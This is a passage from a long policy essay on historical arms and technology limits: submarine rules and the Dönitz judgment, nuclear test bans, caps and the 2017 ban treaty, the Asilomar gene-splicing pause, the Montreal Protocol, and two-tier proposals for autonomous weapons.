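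Admirals therefore had to choose between obeying the rules and using submarines most effectively. The rules would have hurt Germany most, since its surface fleet was too weak to cut off British trade.

Germany accepted the rules nonetheless. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles had banned it from having submarines, but in June 1935 Britain agreed that it could build submarines up to 45% of Britain's submarine tonnage. A week later the First Lord of the Admiralty assured the Commons that Germany had agreed "never again to resort to" unrestricted submarine warfare (Hansard, 1935). Britain had exchanged a ban on possession for a promise about use. It may not have given up much, because Germany was already building submarines in breach of the treaty and Britain was unwilling to stop it by force.

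### The Second World War and the judgment on Dönitz

A German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia* without warning on the day Britain entered the Second World War, apparently because its captain mistook the liner for a warship. German submarines were still under orders to follow the rules. Over the next year both sides loosened the rules. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, and Germany declared zones where its submarines would sink ships on sight. In May 1940 the British Admiralty announced that its forces would sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway.

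Legro, comparing submarines with gas, blames the German navy's belief in attacking trade for the breakdown of limits on submarine warfare. That explanation fits Germany but not the United States. American submariners had trained mainly to fight warships, yet the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost.

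After the war, the Allied tribunal at Nuremberg tried Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines. The judges found that he had broken the 1936 protocol by having neutral ships sunk without warning in the German zones and by ordering captains not to rescue survivors, but they did not hold him guilty for attacks on armed British merchant ships. Dönitz argued that rescue would have endangered the submarines. The judges answered that a captain who could not rescue a crew had to let the ship pass, according to the judgment reproduced by PHDN, a French history site.

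The Nuremberg judges did not base any of Dönitz's sentence on these breaches, citing the Skagerrak order and written answers from the American admiral Chester Nimitz. Nimitz confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day at war. The judges sentenced Dönitz to ten years for other crimes.

The tribunal found Dönitz guilty of breaking the protocol, even though the Allies had broken it too. It did not punish him for the breach, however, because of the Allied violations. The protocol is still in force, with 53 parties, according to lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936*. A captain who breaks it today has reason to expect punishment only if the other side has obeyed it.

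### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy. In a speech published as *The Baruch Plan*, the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, reminded the commission's members that their task included eliminating atomic weapons from national arsenals and creating safeguards "by way of inspection and other means". The governments had accepted abolition on paper, but they disagreed about the order of the steps.

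Baruch presented the American plan on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors, and would license and inspect the rest. American experts had concluded that inspectors alone could not stop states from making bombs, because a plant that made fuel for power stations could also make material for bombs. A state that broke the rules would face punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system was working.

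Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later. He proposed a convention that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require countries to destroy existing ones within three months, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021). Governments would work out controls afterwards. Only the United States had any bombs, probably about nine.

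Each proposal put the early risks on the other side. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories to foreigners and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs while nobody could check what Soviet scientists were doing. Stages could have made the risks less uneven, for example if the United States had destroyed a number of bombs each time the Soviet Union opened a group of sites. But Americans would still have known how to build a bomb, and their bombers could have used a map of Soviet industry even if the agreement collapsed.

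Critics of the American plan said it "postponed everything essential" by making abolition wait for a series of conditions that would be slow to meet. The phrase comes from a later parliamentary paper at the National Library of New Zealand, which also records the complaint that the Americans lost interest in inspection once the Soviet Union offered some. They had a reason to, since the Soviet Union's 1947 proposal was for periodic inspections of declared plants, which would probably have missed a secret plant.

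A better sequence probably would not have saved the talks. According to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin was determined to have a bomb, and Soviet documents show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. President Truman did not intend to give up American bombs first. The commission approved a version of Baruch's plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

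### Test limits, non-proliferation and caps

Governments still called for complete disarmament in the 1950s, but they began to negotiate about narrower things, starting with testing. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. The pause had no inspections and no agreed way of ending it. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the United States followed within weeks, and in 1962 the two countries carried out more tests than in any other year.

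The talks on a permanent test ban stalled over inspections. Instruments could detect explosions in the air from far away, but could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered two or three. That summer the two countries agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground.

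Later agreements had the same pattern of restricting some things and leaving others free.

| Agreement | What it restricted | What it left free |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | The arsenals of five states, which promised to negotiate on disarmament |
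| SALT I, 1972 | The number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers | Warheads on each missile; bombers |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Missiles on ships and aircraft |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers for each side | Warheads in storage; short-range weapons |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each side | The same |

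Both powers did more of what these agreements still allowed. After 1963 they carried out more tests than they had before, nearly all underground. After 1972 they fitted several warheads to each missile, so the number of warheads rose while the number of launchers stayed the same. Negotiators had limited launchers partly because each side could count the other's by satellite, without inspectors, but could not see how many warheads a missile carried.

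The NPT banned nearly every country from having nuclear weapons, required inspections of civilian nuclear plants, and let the five states that had already tested weapons keep them, without setting an end date. In 1963 President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it now. The treaty's inspections helped by making secret programmes harder, but American and Soviet promises to protect their allies also made bombs less necessary.

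The nuclear agreements show that states sometimes limit weapons that serve their interests, so Douglas's conclusion from the Washington conference that they will hardly do so is too strong. Governments valued nuclear weapons at least as highly as submarines, and still accepted limits on them. Unlike the submarine rules, which took away the submarine's main use, the warhead caps left the main use of nuclear weapons intact, because an American president with 1,550 deployed warheads could threaten retaliation almost as well as one with 6,000.

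### The freeze campaign

In 1980 the American researcher Randall Forsberg wrote a short appeal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and new missiles and bombers to carry them. Earlier negotiators had argued for years over which weapons to count. Forsberg proposed that both sides stop where they were and discuss reductions afterwards.

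The demand for a freeze was easy to understand and spread quickly. Perhaps a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and that November voters approved freeze proposals in eight of the nine states that held a statewide vote. The House of Representatives passed a weakened resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one.

President Reagan objected that a freeze would preserve a Soviet lead in large land-based missiles and that nobody could verify a halt in production. Supporters replied that the two arsenals were roughly equal overall, and that a complete stop would be easier to check than a limit because any new missile would be a violation. Their answer on verification was good for missile tests and deployment, which satellites could observe, but weaker for warhead production, which goes on indoors.

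The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze, but they agreed in 1987 to eliminate a whole class of missiles and in 1991 to cut long-range weapons. These treaties went further than a freeze in limiting numbers, but they let both sides replace old weapons with better ones, which a freeze would have prevented.

The freeze campaign may well have brought Reagan into negotiations sooner. His administration came to office wanting to rearm before it negotiated, yet it proposed talks on long-range weapons in May 1982, when support for the freeze was growing rapidly. Members of Congress under the same pressure demanded that the administration be more flexible in the talks in return for funding the new MX missile, and they later limited the program to 50 missiles instead of 100. In Western Europe, protests against new American missiles helped to produce the "zero option", a proposal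 to ban that whole class of missile, which became the basis of the 1987 treaty.

The campaign deserves less credit for the treaties themselves. The Soviet delegation walked out of the missile talks in late 1983, near the height of the protests. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze. The two sides agreed only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985 and accepted both the zero option and intrusive inspections. Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons also mattered. The campaign might have been needed to put a serious proposal in front of Gorbachev, but it would probably have ended with some cancelled missiles and no treaty if he had not been there to accept it.

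### The ban treaty of 2017

Many states without nuclear weapons grew tired of waiting for the disarmament talks that the NPT required. Like the supporters of the landmine ban, they wrote a treaty without the major powers. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in January 2021.

Parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, produce, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons, according to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). They also may not use nuclear weapons or threaten to use them. By the end of November 2026 the treaty had 75 parties and 26 other signatories, together more than half of the world's countries, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor has any NATO member.

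The treaty does not settle the dispute of 1946. A nuclear-armed state may destroy its weapons and then join, or join first and destroy them by a deadline. In either case a "competent international authority" has to verify the destruction, but the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* explains that the treaty leaves the choice of that authority for later. That was reasonable for a treaty among states with no nuclear weapons to destroy, but a government that had warheads would want to know who would be counting its rivals' warheads.

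NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* reports that opponents say the treaty divides states and could weaken the NPT. There is little sign that it has weakened the NPT. The last three NPT review conferences all failed, but *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes each deadlock to a single regional issue, most recently Iran. There is also little sign of the disarmament the treaty's supporters want, since the nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals and some are expanding them.

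The parties to the nuclear ban treaty held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They adopted a declaration against the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they also agreed on an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

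### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. President Putin offered to keep observing the limits after the treaty ended. President Trump declined, and his Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, called for a new kind of arms control that included China.

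A source told Kommersant that by August the two governments were not discussing the matter and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, had said more about disarmament in 2022. It calls on all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate, which is close to part of what Forsberg demanded.

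### Whether limits took the place of disarmament

Many supporters of the 2017 treaty think decades of managing nuclear weapons made them seem acceptable. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, told the review conference that there is "no such thing as the responsible management of a genocidal capability". Defenders of the older treaties reply that governments accepted the partial limits because they could get nothing else.

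The order of events mostly supports the defenders' case. The attempt to abolish submarines failed in 1921, before any modern rules on them existed, and the attempt to abolish nuclear weapons failed in 1946, before any limits on them, so the limits cannot have caused either failure. The nuclear caps also came with disarmament. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has a little over 12,000 today, though much of that fall followed the end of the Cold War and some of it involved no treaty.

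The test ban is the best evidence for Parke's side. On paper, the two powers were only four or five inspections a year apart on a complete ban in 1963. The partial treaty removed most of the fallout that had frightened the public, and the protests faded. Governments did not finish negotiating a complete ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force. But the two powers were further from a complete ban in 1963 than the inspection figures suggest, since they had not agreed on how inspectors would work, and many American senators opposed a complete ban.

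Abolition came closest in October 1986, when Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik and talked seriously about eliminating all their nuclear weapons. They failed to agree because Gorbachev wanted to confine Reagan's planned missile defence system to the laboratory and Reagan refused. They did not give up abolition for a smaller agreement, and signed the ban on medium-range missiles only fourteen months later.

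Ten months after New START expired, the United States and Russia are negotiating neither new limits nor abolition. If limits had kept disarmament off the agenda, their expiry might have revived it. The absence of talks is only weak evidence that limits were not the obstacle, because ten months is a short time and the hostility that ended the treaty would have made any agreement difficult.

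## Gene splicing and ozone-destroying chemicals: how a pause ends and how limits become a ban

In 1974 a group of American biologists asked for a pause in some gene-splicing experiments. Unlike the nuclear test pause of 1958, this one had a stated condition for ending. After about seven months safety rules replaced it, and officials later relaxed them. By contrast, governments tightened their limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that did most to damage the ozone layer. In 1987 they agreed to halve CFC consumption by the late 1990s, and in 1992 that richer countries would end it by 1996.

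### From a cancelled experiment to a call for a pause

To splice genes, a biologist cuts DNA from two organisms with enzymes that leave matching ends, so pieces from one can join pieces from the other. One piece is usually a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosomes. The biologist puts the combined DNA, called recombinant DNA, into a bacterium, which copies it every time it divides. The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) explains that scientists could now move genes between species that had probably had little genetic contact before. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut.

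In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course she attended, feared that the bacteria could spread cancer genes among people and urged Berg to stop. Berg saw no real danger at first but suspended the work that winter, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025). In 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to put frog DNA into bacteria, which copied it. By then the method was simple enough for other laboratories to use.

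Berg and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), in July 1974. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that bacteria could copy. For experiments with other animal DNA, they asked only for care, and they admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated".

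The pause would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. It called for an international meeting early the next year, so a scientist who postponed an experiment knew roughly when others would discuss whether it could go ahead.

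### Why the pause held

Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The pause probably held partly because few laboratories could do the experiments. Boyer's laboratory was a main source of the cutting enzyme, Cohen had the plasmid, and both had signed the letter. Many of the others depended on NIH grants and could expect trouble if they ignored a request that the NIH was acting on. Academics also gain little from an experiment that would cause a scandal when published.

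The pause was also limited to two types of experiment and a few months, and researchers could carry on with most other gene splicing.

Commercial interests had already begun to affect the field. As Yi describes, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the pause that both men had signed. Most scientists in the field did not know about the application. Rivals who expected large profits would have had more reason to break a longer pause.

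### What the Asilomar meeting decided

About 150 people attended the international meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards, which should be strict at first and change as scientists learned more about the risks.

The conference participants had not learned much about the hazards since the letter. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concede in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory. But the participants had realised that they could breed bacteria too weak to multiply there, which might make the experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude".

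The meeting ended the pause because of better containment, though part of that containment relied on weakened bacteria that scientists were still developing. If the 1974 letter had required scientists to evaluate the hazards before resuming the experiments, the pause could have lasted for years, and they might not have kept to it.

The pause became an indefinite ban for a few experiments. These included splicing DNA from highly dangerous microbes, splicing toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

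### How the 1976 guidelines matched safeguards to risk

The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. For each permitted experiment, they required a level of protection on each of two scales. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes both scales. AI developers later adapted this approach for their safety levels.

| Physical containment | Biological containment in *E. coli* |
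|---|---|
| P1: ordinary good laboratory practice | EK1: a standard laboratory strain that seldom settles in the gut |
| P2: limited access, and safety cabinets for work that makes a spray | EK2: a weakened strain and carrier whose spliced DNA survives outside the laboratory at most once in 100 million |
| P3: separate rooms, air flowing inwards, all open work in cabinets | EK3: the same, confirmed by tests in animals |
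| P4: an isolated facility with air locks, showers and treated waste | |

Suppose a biologist wants to isolate the chicken gene for a protein in egg white. She cuts up all of the chicken's DNA and splices the fragments into bacteria. Nobody knows what most of the fragments do, and some may contain dormant viruses, so she needs P3 and EK2. If she started with a fragment that was 99% pure and free of harmful genes, she could drop one level on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Once she has isolated bacteria that carry only the gene she wants, and has good evidence that it is harmless, P2 and EK1 are enough.

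The same experiment with human DNA needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. Nobody had an approved EK3 system, so only the few laboratories with P4 facilities could do it. Even the chicken experiment had to wait for an EK2 system certified by the NIH, and the NIH had certified only a few by January 1977. For some experiments, conditional permission worked much like a pause until safer bacteria were available.

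These conditions were stricter than those proposed at Asilomar (*Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*). But they applied only to research that the NIH supported, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Other federal agencies soon adopted them for their own grants, but private companies could choose whether to comply.

### Why the rules became looser

The guidelines called for a review at least once a year, and the NIH began to relax them in late 1978. Scientists had found that animal genes contain stretches that a cell must cut out before it can make a protein. Bacteria cannot do this, so a stray animal gene was unlikely to work in them. In an NIH test, mice that swallowed bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus did not become infected. The NIH later let universities do more of the reviewing and exempted some experiments, according to *Policy and Governance Perspectives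 for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*.

Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to the kind of bacteria the 1974 letter warned about, which suggests that relaxing the rules was reasonable. James Watson, who had signed the letter, went further and called the pause "a silly emotional response", according to the history of science magazine Distillations. His criticism relies on knowledge scientists did not have in 1974, some of which came from the research the letter had asked for.

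A race to make insulin in bacteria was also putting pressure on the rules. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, spliced rat insulin genes into a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the researcher's colleagues kept studying the bacteria after discovering the breach, but eventually destroyed them.

Genentech, the company Boyer had co-founded, avoided the problem by building an insulin gene from chemicals. An artificial gene could not bring unknown human DNA with it, so the company did not need a P4 laboratory. In September 1978 its scientists used the gene to produce insulin in bacteria.

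### The complaint that scientists decided among themselves

The guests at Asilomar included 16 journalists and four lawyers, but scientists set the agenda. At the opening session, David Baltimore excluded human genetic engineering and military uses from the discussion. The organisers considered Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss who would control the technology, but did not invite him.

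This narrow agenda made it much easier to agree in three and a half days. But the people who most wanted to do the experiments were deciding how much risk to accept, and some of that risk would fall on technicians and neighbours. At an earlier meeting in 1973, a Yale scientist had suggested that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with progress against cancer.

Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the neighbours got a say in it. In June 1976 the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings on the plan. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, a record of the hearings, quotes him telling the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations. In July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month pause. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written by critics of the research at the time, says the pause covered only P3 and P4 experiments,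 though later accounts say it covered all gene splicing. The council later extended the pause by four months, according to The Harvard Crimson.

This pause also had a defined next step, a review by a board that the city set up. Its members included clerical workers, doctors and a former mayor. The board heard 75 hours of testimony and decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

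The council, including Vellucci, then voted 9–0 for the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). It made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. Laboratories also had to test their bacteria for antibiotic resistance and try to check whether any had survived in workers' guts. The city banned any experiment that needed more protection than P3 with EK2, which ruled out splicing fragments of human DNA.

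The board's decision weakens the argument that outsiders would have stopped the research if scientists had included them. It also somewhat supports the scientists' technical judgement, since people with no stake in the research reached nearly the same conclusion. But the board considered only safety and set aside the wider questions that Signer had wanted to raise.

The Cambridge rules drove some work away. Walter Gilbert of Harvard took cloning experiments to a British military laboratory at Porton Down. But companies later came to value settled rules. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the biotechnology firm Biogen chose Cambridge in 1980 partly because the political battle there was over. In neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, another firm gave up its plans for a laboratory because residents opposed it.

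### From the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light.

The first treaty on protecting the ozone layer, signed in Vienna in March 1985, set no limits. Governments agreed to cooperate on research and created a framework they could add protocols to, as states had done with the CCW. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

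Governments adopted UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* in September 1987. It limited five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Each party had to keep both its production and its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, within these limits. The treaty restricted new supplies, so people could keep their old refrigerators.

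Parties could choose which CFCs to cut, because the limits applied to a total weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone. A tonne of CFC-11 counts as 1 and a tonne of CFC-113 as 0.8. Suppose a country consumed 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986, a weighted total of 140. To halve this to 70, it could halve both, or keep all its CFC-113 and cut CFC-11 to 30 tonnes. Industries with cheap alternatives could make the early cuts while others looked for substitutes.

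The parties tightened the limits twice in the next five years.

| Agreed | CFC limits for richer countries, compared with 1986 | Halon limits for richer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% cut from 1998 | Freeze from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut from 1995, 85% from 1997, end in 2000 | End in 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut from 1994, end in 1996 | End in 1994 |

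The bans still allowed some exemptions, such as CFCs for asthma inhalers.

### How the parties could tighten the limits without a new treaty

The 1987 text called for expert panels to review the science, the technology and the costs. The parties had to reassess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. They could then change the limits for chemicals already on the list through what the treaty calls an adjustment.

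The parties had to seek consensus on an adjustment, but if they failed they could adopt it by a two-thirds vote, provided the majority accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption. An adopted adjustment bound every party, including those that had voted against it, usually six months after official notice. Unlike in the CCW, a single objector could not block a change, although the largest consumers could if they acted together. In 1990 the parties replaced the consumption test with a requirement for majorities among both developing and richer countries. The Copenhagen adjustments bound all parties from 22 September 1993, according to a translation of the UN handbook on the legal site zakonpravo.kz.

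Controlling new chemicals required an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it, as the International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* explains. States had therefore agreed in advance to faster cuts in the chemicals already covered, but not to limits on others.

The default also favoured cuts. The 50% reduction would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for at least two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it.

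Regular reviews can loosen rules as well as tighten them. The NIH guidelines were also reviewed regularly, and they became looser because the evidence on gene splicing was reassuring. The evidence on ozone became more alarming. Research flights over Antarctica in 1987 linked the ozone loss to chlorine, and in March 1988 scientists reported losses over the northern hemisphere as well. The adjustment procedure let governments act on this evidence within a few years, before opponents could hold up a new treaty.

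### Why countries joined

A country outside the treaty might have attracted CFC factories and sold to everyone else. To prevent this, UNEP's 1987 text required parties to stop importing CFCs from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect in January 1989. Parties also had to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and most parties would then have to stop importing those products from non-parties too. From 1993, a party that sold CFCs to a non-party had to count them as its own consumption. A non-party could avoid the import bans if it showed that it was keeping to the treaty's limits.

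These rules made it costly for an exporting country to stay out, but were less of a threat to a large country that made refrigerators mainly for its own people. Under the 1987 text, developing countries with low consumption could delay their cuts by ten years. The parties also promised to help them obtain substitutes, but did not specify who would pay. China and India did not join at first. In London in 1990, the parties created a fund, financed by richer countries, to cover the extra cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

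### Whether substitutes or regulation moved the industry

One explanation for the treaty's success is that the chemical industry had substitutes ready and stood to profit from a ban on its older products. DuPont, the largest producer, did expect to sell the replacements, which cost several times as much as CFCs. Campaigners who cite the CFC ban as a precedent for other technologies need to answer this explanation, because a ban is much easier when users can buy something else.

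The timing suggests that the prospect of regulation came before the substitutes. DuPont looked for substitutes in the late 1970s, when the United States was banning most CFC aerosols, but largely gave up around 1980, when further limits seemed unlikely. It resumed the work in 1986, as negotiations on the protocol approached. The company knew of chemicals that would work, but few customers would pay more for them while CFCs were legal. When governments agreed in 1987 to halve consumption, manufacturers still had no commercial replacement for CFCs in most refrigerators.

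New evidence also mattered. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after the report of ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Substitutes better explain why governments moved so quickly from a 50% cut to a phase-out. Once the treaty guaranteed that the supply of CFCs would shrink, chemical companies invested in replacements and users looked for ways to do without CFCs. Electronics firms, which had called CFC-113 essential, found that they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. Each review could then consider cheaper alternatives, and each new deadline gave companies another reason to develop them.

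Some of the replacements also caused problems. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) destroy ozone too, though much less, and in 1992 the parties agreed to phase them out as well. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) don't destroy ozone but warm the climate, and the parties agreed to reduce them in 2016.

Governments could also check compliance from outside a country's borders, because CFCs spread through the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although production should have ended worldwide in 2010. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The government then closed illegal factories there, and by 2019 emissions were falling again.

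## Autonomous weapons: from a call for a ban to a mix of prohibitions and rules

Governments that want limits on autonomous weapons have mostly pursued them in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where talks began in 2014. Any one country can block an agreement there, whereas a large enough majority could tighten the Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs for every party. Campaigners first asked for a ban on all fully autonomous weapons. Most supporters of a treaty now want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach.

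### From a pre-emptive ban to human control

Academics were the first to organise against autonomous weapons, forming the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012. In April 2013 a coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which called for a treaty to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before armies deployed them. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers was the obvious precedent.

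Later that year the CCW's parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch. Two more meetings followed, and in 2017 the formal Group of Governmental Experts took over. Its members could not agree on a definition of autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 4* records that Israel thought the weapons were too difficult to define, while Argentina and Mexico wanted a definition that could lead to a ban.

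Any definition of autonomous weapons was awkward, partly because warships had for decades carried guns that shoot down incoming missiles without a sailor approving each shot. A ban on all autonomous weapons would have covered these guns, and navies did not intend to give them up.

To get round the problem, Article 36, a British organisation, proposed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over attacks. Negotiators could then focus less on how autonomous a machine was and more on what a commander must know about a weapon and be able to do with it. In 2019 the campaign centred its proposed treaty on a duty to keep such control, together with bans on certain weapons.

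The ICRC studied autonomous weapons for years before it recommended new law in May 2021. Its position also combined bans with limits. A more recent ICRC paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, explains that the organisation wants to outlaw only the autonomous weapons it finds least acceptable.

### The two tiers applied to one drone

The ICRC's first tier would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people directly. Its second tier would permit other autonomous weapons, but limit their targets, the area, duration and scale of their use, and the situations in which armies use them. In the 2021 version of the proposal, the ICRC suggested allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where no civilians were present. A person also had to be able to intervene and switch the weapon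 off.

Suppose a company makes the Gannet, a drone that circles over an area, compares its camera images with stored ones, and dives on anything that matches. An army could use it in several ways.

| How the Gannet works | Ban demanded in 2013 | ICRC's two tiers |
|---|---|---|
| A. Attacks people carrying rifles | Banned | Banned: targets people |
| B. Attacks tanks, but its software keeps learning in flight, so nobody knows what it will treat as a tank | Banned | Banned: unpredictable |
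| C. Attacks tanks for six hours over 400 square kilometres, including towns | Banned | Drone allowed, but not this use of it |
| D. Attacks up to four tanks in 30 minutes over ten square kilometres of empty desert, while an operator watches and can call it off | Unclear | Allowed |
| E. Finds tanks, but an operator approves each attack | Allowed | Allowed |

The 2013 demand is unclear about version D because campaigners had not settled how much supervision would stop a weapon from being "fully" autonomous. C and D are the same drone on different missions, so the second tier regulates the drone's users more than the drone itself. Even A and D might differ only in a file of target images and a few settings.

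From 2021, France and Germany promoted another form of the two-tier approach. It would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the rest. Few armies want a weapon that their own commanders cannot control, so this ban would constrain them very little. The ban would not necessarily cover version A, which an officer could launch at a chosen place and time.

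### Why autonomy was a harder target than mines or lasers

In 2020 the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign with the earlier ones against landmines and blinding lasers. They chose these cases because people in the debate often cite them, and because both led to bans, the first outside the CCW and the second inside it. They examined how each campaign described the problem, whom it recruited or pressured, and which forum it used.

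They found little wrong with the campaign's recruiting. By May 2020 it had 160 member organisations in 66 countries, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had put the issue on his disarmament agenda. They thought the weaknesses were the message, the type of treaty and the forum.

Landmines and blinding lasers are fairly easy to recognise, but autonomy is a function that an army can add to a drone, a tank or a ship, and a weapon can be more autonomous in one task than in another. From outside, a drone that chooses its own targets may look exactly like one that a pilot steers. Rosert and Sauer argue that this makes autonomous weapons hard to stigmatise, because stigma depends on a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons.

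Autonomous weapons also cause no characteristic injury. Campaigners against mines had photographs of people who had lost limbs, and opponents of laser weapons could describe blindness, which people readily understand and fear. The Gannet's warhead would cause the same wounds whether a person or a computer chose the target, so the principle of unnecessary suffering gives little support for a ban.

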